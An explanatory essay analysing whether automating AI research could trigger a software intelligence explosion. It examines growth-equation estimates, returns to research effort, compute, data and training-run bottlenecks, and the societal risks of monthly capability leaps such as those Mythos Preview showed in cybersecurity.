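Chan and colleagues apply the equation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These values are averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025) made from historical data for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Since λ−β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, as long as the one before.

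For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. For the length of the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software advances take to double the efficiency of training. The total is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
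|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

This is the speed at the end of the 17 months. Nine doublings would take about 40 months at today's pace, so the 17 months would contain a little over three years' worth of progress, most of it near the end. For roughly the first ten months, progress would be less than about twice as fast as it is now. A government watching from outside might not notice much until the pace was climbing steeply.

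The values of λ and β also show why the AI loop differs from older ones. Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of all the routes by which better technology helps produce further improvements, and progress accelerates only if the total is above 1. In Chan and colleagues' equation, existing software directly affects the search for new ideas with a strength of 1−β, or −0.01, so it gives researchers almost no net help. The second route, through the automated workforce, adds λ, or 1.40, which brings the total to 1.39. In semiconductors and other traditional industries, economists have found a direct effect well below 1, so those industries have needed more and more researchers just to keep growing steadily.

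A λ of 1.40 is suspicious, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that their ratio is more reliable.

The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would be about 0.72 and the difference would be 0.28. Each doubling would then take 82% as long as the last, and reaching ten times today's pace would take 12 doublings and about 23 months. This flaw therefore moves the date by six months, but progress would still accelerate.

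The choice of starting speed could matter more, and it works in the other direction. Chan and colleagues begin their calculation at full automation but assume that the first doubling takes as long as it does today, with mostly human researchers in charge. They leave their estimate of 20 million automated researchers out of the calculation. If millions of expert researchers started work, progress should speed up at once. Eth and Davidson roughly guessed that software would then double every month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, the same formula gives ten times today's pace in less than two and a half months.

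The five-week figure therefore depends on three conditions, which Chan and colleagues state. AI systems must already be able to do all AI R&D, which they could not do in September 2026. The returns to research effort must stay at the level estimated from historical data while software quality rises about 500-fold. And nothing else can slow progress, including shortages of compute or data and long training runs.

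### Why progress would not become infinite

Because each doubling in the formula takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.24 months, or just under 19 months. So if progress had reached ten times today's pace after 17 months, software quality in the model would reach infinity less than two months later.

Chan and colleagues reject this reading because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Chan and colleagues also note that economists have tested such equations against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion. As software approaches the limits of what computers can do, r must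 eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

Ord makes the objection precise using what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. If this time has any minimum, however short, only a finite number of rounds can happen by a given date, and since each round adds a finite amount, the total must be finite too. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of chips in two years. Running on the faster chips, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, until they reach infinite speed after four years. This works only if the time needed to design and make a new chip shrinks toward zero.

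The same problem arises well before the equation reaches infinity. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days, while a large training run can now take three months. Companies can improve a model in other ways between training runs, but the continuous equation assumes that they will always manage to.

Ord therefore thinks an explosion would more plausibly happen in stages. Growth would accelerate as AI systems shortened each round of research. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, growth might settle at a constant rate, far higher than today's, and later slow as the systems approached some limit on their abilities.

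Trammell reaches a similar range of outcomes by considering how hard it is to divide up research. He argues that only so many researchers can usefully work at once, and that better coordination tools raise this limit. If the tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard equation holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower too. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation might make AI progress much faster without making it keep accelerating.

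## Whether more research labour outruns diminishing returns

Economists have good evidence that research gets harder as a field advances. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with progress across industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Everywhere they looked, effort was rising while each researcher achieved less. One example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of components on a computer chip. By the time of their study, keeping up that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

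Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but this doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because chip density grew much faster than the number of researchers. Density doubled about every two years, or some 20 times in four decades, while an 18-fold rise in researchers is only a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of density, so r, the returns to research effort, was almost 5.

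The US economy as a whole is very different. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used Bloom and colleagues' data to calculate that productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 0.27. With returns that low, a feedback loop like the one Chan and colleagues describe would fade. Whether it would fade in AI software depends on which of these cases AI software resembles.

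### Estimating r from past data

r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. If both have been growing steadily, an analyst can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by that of research effort, as in the productivity example.

This shortcut can give badly wrong results. Erdil and colleagues tried it on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually complete public records. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted a fuller model to 255 measurements of the program's strength, they got 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut assumes that effort and quality have settled into steady growth together, and Stockfish's had not. The 0.825 itself may not matter much for language models, because chess programs are a poor guide to them and a count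 of automated tests is an odd measure of labour. Even so, in the case with the best data, the fuller analysis moved the estimate of r from above 1 to below it.

AI research has no such records. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues put into their growth equation, studied three subfields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. For each, they had only an average rate of software improvement, not a series of measurements. They also had no direct count of researchers, so they used publications instead. Chan and colleagues describe this measure as the number of unique authors who have published in the field, while Ho and Whitfill describe it in their own post as the number of papers. The measure misses people at companies who improve models without publishing.

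To get an estimate from so little data, Ho and Whitfill used a Bayesian method developed by Erdil and colleagues. It starts with a very wide range of values for λ (how much extra labour helps) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find), then gives more weight to the combinations that fit the observed trend. In Erdil and colleagues' version, the starting assumptions are the same for λ and β, so the odds that r is above 1 are even before any data are included.

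The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models was 1.069 to 3.212. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, both include values below 1.

Even so, in Erdil and colleagues' earlier estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning, more than three-quarters of the probability was above 1. But the estimates for all three subfields use the same method and the same doubtful measure of labour, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

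For a second approach, Ho and Whitfill collected figures on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research input, as they assume, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than the software improved, which implies an r of about 0.96. So for language models, the subfield that matters most here, r is well above 1 when estimated from a count of papers but just below 1 when estimated from a company's actual inputs.

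### How much the timing depends on the estimate

Even an r above 1 could mean a fast explosion or a very slow one, depending on the gap λ−β. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. If T is the length of the first doubling, the time until progress is ten times as fast as at the start is:

t = 0.9 × T ÷ (1 − 2^−(λ−β))

Without the 0.9, the formula gives the total time taken by an endless series of doublings, each shorter than the last. The pace has risen tenfold when nine-tenths of that time has passed. The table uses Chan and colleagues' figure of 4.5 months for the first doubling.

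| λ−β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Software improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57% | 9.5 months | 18-fold |
| 0.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 0.1 | 93% | 60 months | 10 billion-fold |
| 0 or below | 100% or more | Never | None is enough |

The last column is my reason for doubting that a small positive gap would produce an explosion at all.

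With a gap of 0.1, software would have to become ten billion times better before progress was ten times as fast, and r would probably have fallen below 1 long before then.

Knowing r exactly would not settle the timing either. An r of 1.4 could come from a λ of 0.35 and a β of 0.25, a gap of 0.1, or from a λ of 2.8 and a β of 2, a gap of 0.8. Both pairs fall within Erdil and colleagues' 90% intervals for computer vision, but the first gives five years and the second 9.5 months. The second is less believable because its λ is far above 1. If λ is exactly 1, the 90% interval for language models alone still runs from about 11 months to nearly eight years.

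Past data can't easily separate the two exponents because research effort and its results tend to rise together. In the US productivity data, they are so closely correlated that 67 yearly figures are worth only about three for this purpose. From those data alone, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity.

### Why r may be lower

The most serious problem with the estimates is that compute grew throughout the period they cover. Researchers had more chips for experiments each year, so some of the progress attributed to their labour may have come from the additional chips. In a software-driven explosion, the stock of chips would stay roughly fixed, so progress could no longer come from adding more.

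Ho and Whitfill use a standard economic model in which extra labour still helps when compute stands still, but only in proportion to labour's share of research input. They put that share at about a third, based largely on OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. All their estimates of r must then be divided by three, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, too low for an explosion. With Chan and colleagues' average values, each doubling would take about 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time.

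Chan and colleagues acknowledge that growing compute biases r upwards, but they don't estimate by how much. This is a significant omission, because the source of their central estimates does, and divides r by three to correct for it. That correction is uncertain because it depends on how well labour can substitute for compute, but it is large enough to reverse the conclusion.

Some software improvements also bring large gains only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings relatively small gains unless training uses a lot of compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Growth in compute may therefore have kept making new easy discoveries available. Eth and Davidson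 make this point in their report for Forethought and warn that researchers might face much steeper diminishing returns if hardware were fixed.

Trammell thinks there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once, and historical growth rates also could not reveal that limit. In his view, a shortage of researchers has usually held research back more than a shortage of tools for coordinating them, so past data contain little evidence about the tools. With millions of automated researchers, a lack of these tools could become the constraint.

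His example is a factory that makes robots. It could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it brought in, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test more changes at once, but someone would have to build it first. AI research is also partly sequential, since many steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones. If Trammell is right, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

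### Why r may be higher

Most estimates of r cover only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. They leave out gains from post-training and from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. According to Eth and Davidson, a single post-training or scaffolding innovation often improves performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. These gains multiply those from better training algorithms, so Eth and Davidson think including them could as much as double r.

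They suggest that counting new capabilities could plausibly double r again. The usual estimates measure how much less compute a system needs to do the same thing, but a better researcher may be worth more than any number of extra ones. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether this correction would raise or lower r. The returns to greater intelligence might be very high, but intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence could lower r.

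The count of researchers may also be too narrow. Language models use residual connections, which were inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language researchers leaves out the people who did that work. The estimate from OpenAI's inputs has the same problem, because the company draws on academic research. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise r. But many academic ideas may not work at the scale of a frontier model.

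The true value of r could also be higher or lower than estimated, because the estimates use training efficiency, whereas the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two.

Eth and Davidson, who also co-wrote the warning, tried to combine most of these corrections. Their best guess for r was roughly 1 to 4 while compute is growing and 0.5 to 2 with compute fixed. The second range, which is centred on 1 in proportional terms, is the relevant one for a software-driven explosion. It is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it seems a fairer summary of the evidence than 1.2 to 1.9.

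### What would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think analysts have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. If the groups with little compute did nearly as well, dividing by three would be too large a reduction. Another proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Outsiders could do the small runs, but very few organisations have enough compute for runs at frontier scale.

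They would also like to know how much past software progress came from better training data. If most of it did, they would think an explosion less likely, although AI systems might be able to produce better data themselves.

Trammell's proposed experiment would help estimate the timing. Progressively larger groups of AI agents would each try to make a small language model, NanoGPT, more efficient to train. If every group starts from the same code and works only briefly, the problem hardly has time to get harder, so differences between the groups' results would mostly reflect λ. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit on useful group size can rise.

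Frontier companies could improve the estimates without new experiments. Each month, they could record the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, along with the human labour, agent labour and experimental compute used in the research. The most informative months would be those in which one input changed much more than the others. OpenAI may have had such months in the summer of 2026, when its agents' running time rose steeply. Its compute was also growing, but the company could check whether its software then improved faster than the extra compute alone would explain.

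## Four other things that could hold progress back

Even if r is well above 1, progress could stall if automated researchers run short of something that more labour can't supply. Chan and colleagues name four possible bottlenecks: compute, data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time however many researchers there are.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually test an idea by training models with it. If the number of chips is fixed, most automated researchers might be waiting to run experiments, and adding more researchers would achieve little.

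Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, labour can substitute for compute, for instance because researchers with few chips can choose their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute limits what researchers can do, however many there are. Ho and Whitfill assumed it was exactly 1 when they divided r by three.

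The table shows how much research effort could grow if the number of researchers were unlimited and compute never increased. It uses Ho and Whitfill's assumption that compute accounts for two-thirds of research input today.

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible research effort, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0 | No increase |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

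An elasticity just below 1 would still allow a very large jump in speed, though progress would not keep accelerating. At 0.5, millions of automated researchers would speed up progress by less than 50%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and compute prices between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, wages became a smaller share of the companies' research spending and compute a larger one. Whitfill and Wu interpret this shift in two ways, which give opposite results.

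In their first version, research depends on the total amount of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. This suggests that compute and labour can easily replace each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (standard error 0.34).

In the second version, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Those runs have grown so quickly that each such experiment now costs more relative to a researcher's pay, even though each calculation has become cheaper. The companies kept paying for the experiments, which suggests that they could not use researchers instead. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, so the estimate is most naturally read as zero,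 which means that extra researchers without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

The answer therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. If a small model is enough to test an idea, more efficient software lets a company run more tests on the same chips. If the test has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest run, more efficient software doesn't help, because it cuts the compute needed for the test and the run in the same proportion.

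The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Their second version therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that is 27 times higher, with experiments using nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two estimates may define experiments differently, and a constant error would not affect the results. But with a gap this large, there is little reason to trust that the ratio stayed the same for a decade.

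The first version is also less reliable than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call their results qualitatively similar throughout, but this change takes the elasticity from above 1 to below it.

The main workaround is to learn more from small experiments. Researchers already use scaling laws, formulas that predict how a large model will perform from the results of much smaller ones. If a company can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, this is a one-off gain. To escape the bottleneck permanently, automated researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest that automated researchers could also use approaches that need less compute, or make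 advances that need no experiments. These ideas are reasonable, but nobody has measured how much they could help.

Small experiments may also miss the best ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case they describe, better algorithms help only if training runs are large enough, so with a fixed stock of chips, models would eventually stop improving even if the algorithms kept getting better.

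### Data to learn from

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples written by experts. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. Experts may also struggle to demonstrate how to do something better than any person can. Automated researchers might then have excellent training methods but too little data to train models on.

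Developers have found a partial solution, which is to train models on problems where a computer can check the answer. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from this method, which suits those fields because a computer can check a proof or run a program.

In much of AI research, an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, feedback is often slower, noisier and more expensive. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that almost every stage of software work, including testing, takes place on a computer, while drug discovery and chip development need physical tests.

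The workaround therefore works best on the tasks that matter most to the feedback loop, though it doesn't cover all of AI research. Checking whether a program runs faster costs little, but checking whether a new model design will work well at frontier scale costs a lot, and there may be no automatic way to score a decision about which problem to work on. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord suggests that performance may level off on tasks where the system cannot get checkable rewards. AI systems could then become enormously more efficient without becoming better than people at everything.

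Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. If data is scarce, progress might therefore be explosive in software and mathematics but slow in fields that rely on real-world evidence. The narrow progress could still spread, for example if AI systems discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

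Researchers disagree about how much past progress depended on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis that finds most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely to matter. They also cite another that attributes most of that progress to better data. They think filtering internet text more carefully probably brings a one-time gain, whereas AI systems could help produce a continuing supply of post-training exercises.

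### The slowest 5% of the work

Amdahl's law would also limit the feedback loop. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI systems can speed up 95 days of the work. Only people can do the other five days' work, and they do it at their usual speed.

| Speed of AI on its 95 days of work | Length of the whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14.5 days | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 days | 16.8 times |
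| 1,000 times | 5.1 days | 19.6 times |
| Unlimited | 5 days | 20 times |

Going from 100 to 1,000 times faster saves less than a day. By then, better AI systems hardly speed up the research that produces their successors, so the feedback loop has almost stopped.

A company could work around this by automating more of the five days. It could also move people from the automated work to the remaining tasks, but this helps only if more people can do those tasks faster. The human share of the work has to keep shrinking for research to keep accelerating.

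Slow parts can also limit the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that has to run two processes, each using half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double its performance. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up while AI systems improve the parts they are good at, then slows when the other parts become the bottleneck.

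*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument that slow tasks need not prevent an explosion. It models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers improve software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

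Two sectors can keep accelerating together even if neither could alone, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up further software progress by 0.8%, and a 1% improvement in chips speeds up further chip progress by 0.6%. Both figures are below 1%, so neither sector can keep accelerating by itself. Now suppose 1% better chips also speed up software progress by 0.4%, and 1% better software speeds up chip progress by 0.3%. The standard formula gives the loops a combined strength of 1.06, just above the 1 needed for both sectors to keep accelerating.

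Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain the condition for general readers in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They write that growth is explosive when each dollar spent on running AI models eventually brings back more than a dollar of output.

In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. The researchers also found that bottlenecks need not prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

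These results support the September warning less than they may seem to, because they include hardware and the economic growth that pays for it, while the warning concentrates on an explosion from software alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 65% from better chip technology alone and about 80% from greater chip production alone, compared with 50% from software alone. But both hardware feedback loops are slower than the software one, and new data centres can run into local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

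The condition about fast automation also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because slow tasks can't hold progress back for long if automation always reaches them in time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will matter. Tadepalli's model, in which an explosion can begin before full automation, doesn't resolve this uncertainty either, because it leaves out compute bottlenecks.

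### Training runs that take months

A company can't shorten a three-month training run just by adding researchers, because many of the steps have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell explains that extra chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but it needs faster chips or other technical advances to finish each sequence of steps sooner.

Long training runs would make acceleration harder, though they would not stop progress. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, it improves about 1.6-fold in a three-month training round. To progress ten times as fast, a company would have to improve its software about 100-fold in every round or make the rounds much shorter.

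Chan and colleagues propose two workarounds. A company can keep improving the same model through post-training, without starting a new training run, or it can use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a better model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

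Ord argues that the quickest improvements may not be enough on their own. An agent can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, while improving pre-training takes months and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. But scaffolding is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so the gains from redesigning it would probably run out quickly unless the underlying model improved too.

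Ord also works out that progress could become infinite in a finite time if and only if the lengths of all future rounds add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an unlimited one.

Rounds can keep getting shorter and still add up to an infinite length of time, as they would if the nth round took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on). But in Solomonoff's chip example, each round takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is finite, and even a small fixed gain per round would produce infinite progress within it.

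Ord's result rules out a mathematical infinity if rounds have a minimum length, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require an infinity. If every round takes three months, and software improves twofold in the first, fourfold in the second and 16-fold in the third, progress accelerates sharply even though the rounds don't get shorter. Ord thinks this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, is much more likely than standard models suggest. Governments need to know how large the gains per round could become, which can't be worked out from a minimum round length.

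### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The sceptics' best argument is that any one of these constraints could stop an explosion. Automation would make research labour abundant, so whatever was still scarce would set the pace. In a software-driven explosion, chips would be scarce by assumption. Sceptics can point to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Software has progressed rapidly for decades, but compute was growing all that time, so this record doesn't refute the sceptics.

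Chan and colleagues reply that more research can loosen the constraints. Automated researchers could learn to get more from small experiments, generate their own training data, take over the remaining human tasks and make training more efficient. So the constraints might not hold, but automated researchers would have to loosen them faster than they ran into them, and there is little evidence that they could. Even if the sceptics are right, there could still be a great deal of disruption. A 20-fold speed-up that levelled off would not be self-sustaining, but it would still compress 20 months of progress into one.

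Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to test the whole loop without modelling each constraint separately. In their model, whether an acceleration can sustain itself without extra people or chips depends on how much each improvement in AI capabilities adds to research effort. If slow human tasks or compute shortages hold research back, each improvement will add little.

Their threshold of 15% comes from two estimates. First, software efficiency and total research input have both grown about threefold a year, so they assume that tripling research input eventually triples efficiency. Second, tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, a seven-point gain must triple research input again, which requires an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic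 would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff at the end. That works out to about 9% per point, so seven points would less than double research effort. The true gain is probably lower, because the staff's estimate is probably too high and labour is only one input to research.

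The conclusion that the loop fell short is reasonable but uncertain. The threefold figure for software efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year, which covers all stages of training. If efficiency grew that fast while research input grew only threefold, the threshold would be about 7% per point, and the 9% would exceed it. But research input may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

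The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the same assumption gives 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A company could get a much better estimate by giving its newest model to some randomly chosen research teams and the previous model to others, then comparing how much research each group completes.

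## What a "Mythos-level moment" every month would mean for society

If AI research accelerated, most people would see new AI abilities arrive before they had got used to the last ones. This has been compared to a "Mythos-level moment" every month, a reference to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that showed in spring 2026 how good AI had become at hacking. The comparison is attributed to Alan Chan, the September warning's first author, but it appears in neither the paper nor GovAI's summary.

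### What Mythos Preview could do

Testers measure hacking skill with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an attacker must break into and work through step by step. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had two ranges that covered a full attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both, including Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. It was also the only model to complete all of the institute's tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, under limits that the institute had deliberately set low.

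Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes these results from a post by Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Graham called the model "a step change in autonomous cybersecurity capabilities" and said that the security company XBOW had confirmed this in a separate evaluation the same week. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it did not run either evaluation. A bigger reservation is that a simulated network is easier to attack than a company whose security staff are watching for intruders.

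Anthropic first released the model as part of Project Glasswing, in which the company and its partners were fixing software flaws that attackers could exploit. The case for restricting a model like this is that finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. If defenders get the model first, they have some time to repair flaws before attackers have anything as good.

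The policy commentator Dave Kasten, whom Hashim quotes in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, said Anthropic had released Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew of it. Kasten was reacting to an executive order on AI that President Trump had just signed. He called its 30-day review period a "reasonable compromise", but said the bigger question was how much the government would learn about powerful models that companies were using internally.

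If officials went a month without knowing about a model and then took 30 days to review it, they would finish about two months after it appeared. If a model as important as Mythos Preview appeared every month, Anthropic's staff could be using the second and third by the time officials had finished reviewing the first.

### How fast one a month would be

The speed-up needed for one Mythos-level moment a month depends on how often they happen now, and there is no agreed count because the term has no agreed definition. If Mythos Preview was a once-a-year event, progress would have to be 12 times as fast as today, slightly more than the tenfold acceleration in the paper. If comparable models already arrive every three months, a threefold speed-up would be enough.

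The table shows when each speed-up would occur in Chan and colleagues' growth calculation, which starts at full automation and assumes that nothing else slows progress.

| How often such a moment happens now | Speed-up needed for one a month | Months after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 3 times | 13 |
| Every 6 months | 6 times | 16 |
| Every 12 months | 12 times | 17 |

The definition matters less than one might expect, because progress in the calculation is accelerating so steeply by then that the strictest version is met less than five months after the loosest. If the calculation is right, monthly moments fairly describe its later stages.

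Such moments may come less often than monthly. The tenfold acceleration applies only to software, whereas AI models have so far gained from additional chips too. If the two contribute equally to today's progress, software that improved ten times as fast without additional chips would make overall progress only five times as fast, and a once-a-year event would happen about every ten weeks.

A "moment" can also come partly from steady improvement crossing a threshold. A model that can carry out 19 of the 20 steps in an attack still doesn't get in, but a slightly better model does. This can look like a sudden leap to everyone except the people running the tests. The British institute could recognise what Mythos Preview had done because it already had a test range that no earlier model could clear. If leaps came every month, some would probably be in fields where nobody had prepared a hard enough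 test.

### When threats move faster than remedies

The first of three dangers Chan and colleagues describe is that AI capabilities grow faster than society can steer or adapt to them. Steering means avoiding a danger, for example by agreeing to slow down or not to develop a particular capability, while adapting means learning to live with the danger. An intelligence explosion would leave less time for both because it would bring forward biological and cyber attacks, labour market disruption and other risks that might otherwise be years away.

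The frequency of the shocks matters as well as their size. Suppose each new model exposes enough software flaws to keep maintainers busy for three months. If one such model came out each year, they would finish the repairs with nine months to spare. If one came out every month, they would still have two years of repairs left after the first year, and they would have to work three times as fast to keep up.

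AI might help them do that. Chan and colleagues think that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, threats and defences could both move at the speed of AI systems and so keep pace with each other. An AI system that finds a flaw can often suggest a fix, which another can test. Defenders may even have an advantage if they get the best models first.

But a repair protects only the organisations that install it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that human procedures could slow defenders down even in cybersecurity. An attacker can act without permission and needs only one unprotected machine. A hospital may have to check that an update won't interfere with its equipment and then wait until it can switch the equipment off, and faster AI does little to shorten that delay.

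A more demanding example came at the start of December 2026, when three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, issued their own. Both statements urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197*. To follow this advice, an organisation has to find every place where it uses the old encryption, replace it, and make sure its systems can still communicate with everyone else's. AI can do much of the searching and rewriting, but millions of organisations still have to decide to make the change.

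Biology is harder for defenders. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

Suppose a vaccine takes 60 days to design and 300 days to test, make and deliver. If AI made the design work 100 times as fast, the total would fall from 360 days to about 301, a saving of only 16%. Still, if cases were doubling every week, starting vaccination eight weeks earlier would mean starting with less than 1% as many cases. But the virus would continue to spread during the 300 days of testing, manufacturing and delivery.

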